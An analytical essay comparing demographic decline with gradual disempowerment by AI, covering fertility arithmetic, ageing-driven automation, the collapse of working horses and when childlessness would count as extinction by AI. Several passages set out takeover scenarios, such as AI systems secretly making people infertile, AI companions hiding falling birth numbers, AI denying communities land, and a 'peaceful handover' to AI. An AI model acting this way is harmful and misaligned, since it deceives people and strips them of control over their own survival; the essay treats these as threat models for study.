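Geruso and Spears reply in *With a Whimper* that two things have to be true for high-fertility groups to reverse the decline. The groups must go on having large families, and enough of their children must stay. If members average *f* children and a share *s* of those children remain and live the same way, the group multiplies by (*f* ÷ 2.1) × *s* each generation. It grows only if *s* is greater than 2.1 ÷ *f*. (This leaves out converts, who would make growth easier.)

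| Children per woman in the group | Share of children who must stay for the group to hold its size |
|---|---|
| 6 | 35% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 2.5 | 84% |
| 2.1 | 100% |

If women in a group of 400,000 people averaged six children each and 85% of those children stayed in the group, it would grow about 2.4-fold each generation and reach 8 billion in around 330 years. With 2.5 children per woman and the same share staying, it would barely grow. Below 2.1 children per woman, the group couldn't maintain its size even if every child stayed.

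Fertility in these groups has been falling. Geruso and Spears divide Indian women into 16 groups by education, religion and where they live, and find that fertility fell in all 16. They write that "high fertility" used to mean six children per woman, now means 2.5, and may soon mean 1.8. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick guess that very religious societies are probably the only ones that will sustain 1.8, but add that AI or changes in the make-up of the population could alter everything.

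Children also tend to leave high-fertility communities. Studies find a positive but small link between people's family size and their parents'. Geruso and Spears cite work by the economist Tom Vogl showing that where women average fewer than three children, differences in fertility between families raise the overall rate by only about 4%, which would turn 1.5 children per woman into 1.56. They also doubt that a small, close community could keep its discipline if it grew to hundreds of millions of people who had to live and work everywhere.

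In simulations that Geruso and Spears cite, a small group with consistently very high fertility needs about seven centuries to have a major effect on the world's population. This is good evidence that such groups wouldn't prevent depopulation, because seven centuries is far too slow to stop a steep decline. It is weaker evidence that they wouldn't prevent extinction. If everyone else averaged 1.5 children per woman, there would still be about 3 million people outside the group after 700 years.

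A single community of 50,000 people that kept its numbers steady would be enough to prevent low birth rates from ending the species, however small families became elsewhere. Low birth rates alone could end humanity only if fertility stayed below replacement, after accounting for people who leave, in every community that has ever resisted the trend and in every new one that formed over the following centuries. These communities could include small secular groups that favor large families, as well as religious ones like the Amish.

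### What a shrinking population would suffer first

Harms more likely than extinction would arrive much sooner. According to Spears and colleagues, if fertility worldwide settled at 1.2 children per woman and people still retired at 65, there would eventually be about 150 older adults for every 100 of working age. That is three times Japan's ratio in 2019. Fewer people also means fewer researchers, and the economist Charles Jones doubts that better education could make up for the loss. He told Stanford GSB that if the population is shrinking towards zero, it is hard to imagine one highly educated person replacing a billion people. Wolfgang Lutz and Guillaume Marois, however, argue that persistently low fertility can be sustainable and even economically desirable, in a commentary summarised by IIASA, the research institute where they work.

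Geruso and Spears worry about extinction mainly because a small population could be easier for something else to destroy. At 1.5 children per woman, the population would shrink to 10 million in about 600 years. If the disease from the RAND example, which killed 99.99% of people, struck then, it would leave only 1,000 alive. A smaller economy might also make it harder to develop vaccines or detect asteroids.

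Humanity can survive with a small population. Fewer than 10 million people were alive at any time during most of prehistory, but they had enough children to recover from a disaster. If the survivors of a future catastrophe kept having only 1.5 children per woman, their population would not recover, so recovery would depend on whether the catastrophe led them to want more children.

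## How does demographic decline differ from disempowerment by AI, and can the two combine?

Critch and Tsimerman leave infertility and falling birth rates out of their taxonomy because killings are more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent. They apologise in case the omission is a conceptual or moral failing. Leaving out current birth rates seems reasonable, but abruptness isn't quite the right reason.

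A danger is urgent if the last chance to prevent it comes soon, which may be long before anyone dies. In the story about robots and farmland, people eventually starve, but they probably lose their last good chance to prevent it earlier, when governments give robots legal rights and political power. With falling birth rates, the last chance comes very late. At 1.5 children per woman, humanity would take about 1,400 years to shrink to a thousand people, and almost any generation along the way could decide to have larger families.

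Universal infertility, by contrast, would be an emergency even though it would kill no one. If nobody could conceive from tomorrow, the last people might live for another 110 years. But today's newborn girls would be in their mid-forties in about 45 years, and after that a cure would probably come too late unless someone had stored eggs or embryos.

### Two slow processes compared

Gradual disempowerment is also slow compared with a war or a pandemic, so it is the form of AI risk that most resembles demographic decline.

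| | Demographic decline | Gradual disempowerment by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Women average fewer than about 2.1 children | Firms, states and cultures stop needing people |
| Speed | Centuries or millennia to reach extinction | Unknown; many scenarios cover decades |
| Who decides | Couples, one child at a time | Owners and officials, and later the AI systems they rely on |
| Do people keep control meanwhile? | Yes, though they are fewer and older | Less and less |
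| Can a later generation reverse it? | Yes, while enough people are able and willing to have children | Only if people still have leverage or AI systems allow it |
| Early signs | Births per woman | Labour's share of income; decisions that no person approves |
| Remedies | Support for parents, with little lasting effect so far | Keeping people necessary; agreements to limit automation |

Demographic decline and disempowerment by AI can both happen without anyone choosing them. Couples decide whether to have another child and companies decide whether to automate another job, and the combined effect of these decisions may be something that none of them wanted.

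But competition works against people who resist automation, while population growth favours people who resist the trend towards small families. The freight company that keeps a manager's approval loses customers to the one that doesn't. A couple can have four children even if the neighbours have none, and their descendants will become a larger share of the population if enough of the children stay in the community and have large families too. This is probably the most important difference between the two threats, because one minority that keeps having large families can stop demographic decline from ending in extinction, whereas a minority that refuses to automate may just become poor.

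Demographic decline is also easier to foresee than disempowerment, because birth figures show it coming decades before it starts. Disempowerment has no equally good measure. Wages, for example, may even rise before they collapse, as in the model that Kulveit and colleagues present.

Neither demographic decline nor disempowerment by AI has a proven remedy. A government whose baby bonus fails can try something else for the next generation, but people who fail to keep control of AI might not get another chance.

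### Would AI transform the world first?

One reason to dismiss low birth rates is that AI will probably transform society long before the population gets small. Researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2042 or 2098, depending on the question's wording, and the UN expects about 10 billion people to be alive at the end of the century.

The argument holds even if those dates are badly wrong. If AI had only a 1% chance of transforming the world in any given year, the chance that it still hadn't done so after 300 years would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 0.1% a year, that chance would be 74% after 300 years and 25% after 1,400. Anyone who expects low birth rates to run their full course without transformative AI has to think such AI is very unlikely in any century, or impossible.

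However, this shows only that nobody can predict births in the year 2400, not that birth rates will recover. Even if AI transforms medicine, work and war, people might still want only one child.

The forecast of AI could also be wrong over the decades that matter for pensions and hospitals. If a country ignores its shortage of nurses because it expects robots to look after its old people, and the robots don't work, it will have too few people to provide that care. Even a 10% chance of that is worth some preparation. A shortage of researchers might delay AI, but probably not while the world's population is still growing.

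A country could face both a labour shortage and job losses from AI. It could run short of care workers while its translators lose their jobs, or it could have a labour shortage first and mass unemployment later. If AI can do every job, however, a shrinking workforce need not reduce output.

### Killing people and not having children

Philosophers distinguish *going extinct*, the process by which humanity ends, from *being extinct*, the state of the world afterwards. On one view, only the process matters morally. On this view, killing all 8.2 billion people would be terribly wrong, but no worse than killing 8.2 billion out of 9 billion, since the same number would die. If everyone freely chose to have no children, the resulting extinction might not be bad at all, because nobody would be left to suffer from humanity's absence.

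Others also count what humanity would lose by not existing, such as future happiness, art and knowledge. Suppose humanity could otherwise last a million years. If it died out through low births in 1,400 years, it would still lose 99.86% of that time, almost as much as if everyone were killed today. On this view, the killing is a wrong in addition to the lost future.

Both views have awkward consequences. If all that matters is how extinction happens, the end of all music and family life is no loss as long as the last people are content, which many people find hard to believe. If the lost future matters enormously, that might seem to justify withholding contraception, though someone can hold this view and still deny that any particular woman owes the species a child. Unlike preventing murder, forcing up the birth rate restricts people who have done nothing wrong.

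This asymmetry is a better moral reason than abruptness for treating omnicide separately. Someone who is killed loses their life and could have objected, while someone who is never conceived can't object.

Even a voluntary decline would involve some suffering. The last generation would grow old with nobody younger to care for them, unless machines did.

### Could a peaceful handover to AI be acceptable?

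Some people think humanity could reasonably give way to AI if it happened peacefully. They argue that AI systems can gain power without making people poorer, and may be beings whose aims deserve respect. Parents don't usually regret that their children grow up and take over. People could live on their property, as pensioners do now. Each individual is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet the law protects most of them.

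Critics question what people could offer once machines did everything better. People would still have land and capital, but their share of both would shrink if AI systems earned higher returns. Critics also doubt that human laws would bind AI systems much more capable than people.

The comparison with pensioners is weaker than it looks. Young people vote for pensions partly because they expect to be old one day, and many already have elderly parents, but AI systems will never become human. AI systems might still need property law to deal with one another, and including people could take few resources, but the law could work well for AI systems without protecting humans. Societies have often protected citizens' property carefully while denying the same protection to slaves or foreigners.

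The moral part of the argument depends on whether AI systems can have lives that go well or badly, which nobody knows. If they can't, a world they ran after humanity died out would contain none of the happiness that was supposed to justify the handover. If they can, they might be the kind of successors Greaves has in mind, but that still wouldn't justify harming anyone now alive. A handover in which people kept their homes and gradually stopped having children would avoid that objection, so falling birth rates matter to this debate even though they reduce the population slowly.

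### Ageing speeds up automation

Employers who can't find enough workers have a reason to buy machines. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) compared countries' use of industrial robots between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing by the ratio of workers over 56 to those aged 21 to 55. When this ratio rose by 10 percentage points, a country typically added 1.6 more robots per thousand workers. The average increase over the period was three. Ageing alone explained about 35% of the differences between countries. In 2014 the United States had 8.4 robots per thousand industrial workers, while Japan had 13.8, Germany 17.1 and South Korea 19.7.

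Robots might have caused some of the ageing, for instance if young workers left countries where machines had taken jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore repeated the analysis using only the ageing predicted by birth rates from decades earlier, which robots can't have affected, and got a very similar result. They also found that fast-ageing countries develop and export more automation technology, so low birth rates in Germany could speed up automation in countries with much younger populations.

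The finding may not apply to present AI. Factory robots replace manual work, which people tend to find harder as they age, while an AI system that drafts contracts replaces a different kind of worker. Ageing had no similar effect on the adoption of computers. The effect on robot adoption also came from the mix of ages, not from slower population growth itself.

Robots that fill vacant jobs needn't put anyone out of work. According to MIT News, robots have displaced relatively more people in the United States than in Germany, where they have done more to make up for missing workers. Acemoglu thinks this may explain why workers in Germany, Japan and South Korea have fared less badly. But scarce workers can normally demand better pay and conditions, and robots that fill vacancies weaken that advantage. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that in the industries most open to automation, ageing raises productivity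 and lowers labour's share of income. An ageing country could therefore take the first step towards disempowerment without the warning sign of rising unemployment.

Ageing also weakens people's leverage more directly. In the projection by Spears and colleagues with 150 older adults for every 100 of working age, only 40% of adults would be young enough to work. The other 60% could vote, but they couldn't strike, and they would depend on pensions or savings that the law protects. Even without AI, they would be in much the same position as people living on a universal basic income.

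### What might AI do to birth rates?

AI could raise births by making people richer. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) presents an economic model in which couples choose how much to spend, how much to save and how many children to have. Each child takes up some of the time they could spend working. When AI becomes more productive, wages rise and couples have slightly more children. Higher wages also mean that parents give up more pay for each hour they spend on their children, but in this model the extra income has a larger effect on births.

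Longer lives have the opposite effect, because people who expect a long retirement save more and have fewer children. If AI lengthened lives through medical advances, it might therefore raise births in one way and lower them in another.

The rise in births depends on AI making workers more valuable. If AI can replace them easily enough, both wages and births fall. Yango considers this unrealistic because replacing workers would have to be much easier than standard estimates for automation suggest. But those estimates can only reflect past and present technology, while the argument for gradual disempowerment assumes AI that can do nearly everything people do. The model therefore provides little reassurance about that scenario, and its results are not observations of how actual couples behaved.

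AI might lower births in other ways. Someone content with an AI companion may never look for a human partner. People who can't find a secure first job may put off having children, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen have found lower employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI. If AI drives up the price of land, young renters may not be able to afford a bigger home.

It would be hard to tell yet how much AI affects fertility. Fertility was falling across most of the world long before AI companions existed, so a further fall in 2025 or 2026 could simply continue that trend. Comparing workers in jobs that are exposed to AI with workers in jobs that aren't would help, but it will take about 20 years to learn whether women who are 25 now have fewer children or just have them later.

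AI could also remove governments' economic motive to encourage larger families. Singapore sets aside billions for parents partly because it needs future workers and taxpayers. A government that got its revenue from machines would lose that motive and might see children mainly as a cost, though it could still support families because voters wanted it to.

### What happened to working horses

Soares's comparison of people to horses is useful here because horse numbers fell mainly through low births. As tractors replaced them, the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from 26.7 million in 1918 to fewer than 3 million by 1960, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001).

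The number of horses and mules fell mostly because farmers bred fewer of them. Minnesota raised about 63,000 colts in 1910 but only around 20,000 in 1922 (Peters, 1923, *The Colt as a Profitable Farm Product*). Nationally, more old horses were dying than colts were growing up to replace them. Olmstead and Rhode note that by 1931 breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million horse and mule colts needed each year to keep numbers steady. A shortfall of 650,000 a year adds up to 13 million in 20 years. Numbers fell by about 11 million between 1920 and 1940, so low breeding is enough to explain that part of the collapse.

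Slaughter contributed more to the decline in later years. In *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, Csorba (1959) reports that the number of animals killed for animal food equaled only 6% of the herd's decline in 1940, but an average of about 40% of the yearly decline from 1948 to 1958. His yearly totals, which cover only federally inspected plants, add up to about 3.4 million animals slaughtered between 1940 and 1958, while the herd shrank by about 11.4 million. Many of the slaughtered animals were probably old and would have died within a few years anyway.

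Breeders were responding to prices. Olmstead and Rhode find that when the price of a grown horse fell by a lasting 10% relative to the cost of raising one, the number of colts fell by about 7–9% relative to the whole herd.

The change was hard to see from the total number of horses. Tractors made horses and their feed cheaper, which kept horses competitive for a while, and many farms used both. Animals still supplied 60% of the pulling power on farms in 1930, but by the mid-1920s they already made up only 15–30% of *new* power in most years. For people, the equivalent warning might be a fall in hiring while total employment still looked healthy. Experts can miss such signs. In 1923 Peters advised the average farmer to start raising colts again, because he expected the need for horses to largely stop falling within a few years.

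The analogy fails in one important respect, because owners decided how many foals their horses had, and by 1920 the country had more than 8 million geldings and only 129,000 stallions. People decide for themselves whether to have children, and they do it for love, religion or company rather than for profit. They can also own land, vote and organise. An economy that no longer needed workers would therefore not automatically stop people from having babies, unless someone took control of human reproduction or made children impossible to feed.

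In Thailand, Singapore and South Korea, births have already fallen further below replacement than they did for horses. All three countries are below half of replacement, which is about 1.05 children per woman, even though no one controls human births the way breeders controlled those of horses. The human decline will be slower only because people live longer and have children later.

In the story by Critch and Tsimerman, machines take the farmland and people starve. Horses, by contrast, declined in number before they lost their land. American farmers used 93 million acres of crops to feed horses and mules in 1915 but only 5 million in 1960, because there were fewer animals to feed. If human numbers also fell first, a machine economy could take over farmland without starving anyone.

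Horses didn't die out, either. The United States had about 5.3 million in 1999, almost all of them for recreation.

### When would a lack of children count as extinction by AI?

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt doesn't count it as extinction if people make an informed decision to stop existing when they could have continued. His definition is about a takeover, but the same test works for a gradual loss of control. The cases below all end with no people left.

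| What happens under AI rule | An informed choice to cease? |
|---|---|
| AI systems secretly make everyone infertile | No |
| People want children but can't get the land or food to raise them | No |
| AI companions discourage people from having children and hide how few babies are being born | Probably not |
| Everyone has land, food and accurate information, and agrees to be the last generation | Yes |

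Actual demographic decline would be harder to classify. Billions of couples might each make an informed choice to have one child or none, without anyone deciding that humanity should end. Each couple might assume that others were having enough children. It isn't obvious that these private choices would add up to a decision by humanity to die out.

A more practical test is whether a community that wanted to continue could get the land, food and medical care it needed, and be free to raise its children in its own way. If AI systems or their owners denied it any of these, they would be partly responsible for human extinction, even if most people had chosen not to have children. It would be strange to blame disempowerment if every such community had what it needed and still died out.

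Greenblatt's 300-year limit would also usually exclude extinction through ordinary low fertility, whatever its cause. For the population to shrink from 8 billion to a thousand in that time, women would have to average only about 0.43 children each, roughly half South Korea's present rate. The limit is convenient for a forecast, but it would be a poor guide to responsibility. If AI systems denied people the means to raise children and the last person died after 500 years, the extinction would still be involuntary.

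The greatest danger in combining the two processes is that disempowerment would remove the main protection against low birth rates, which is the existence of determined groups with large families. These groups can keep the species going only while they keep their land and independence, and a growing machine economy might need the land. Low birth rates would in turn make disempowerment more dangerous, because a refuge of ten thousand people averaging 1.5 children per woman would shrink to about a thousand after seven generations. AI systems trying to keep humanity alive would then have to feed and protect people and also either create a world in which people wanted children or take control of human reproduction.
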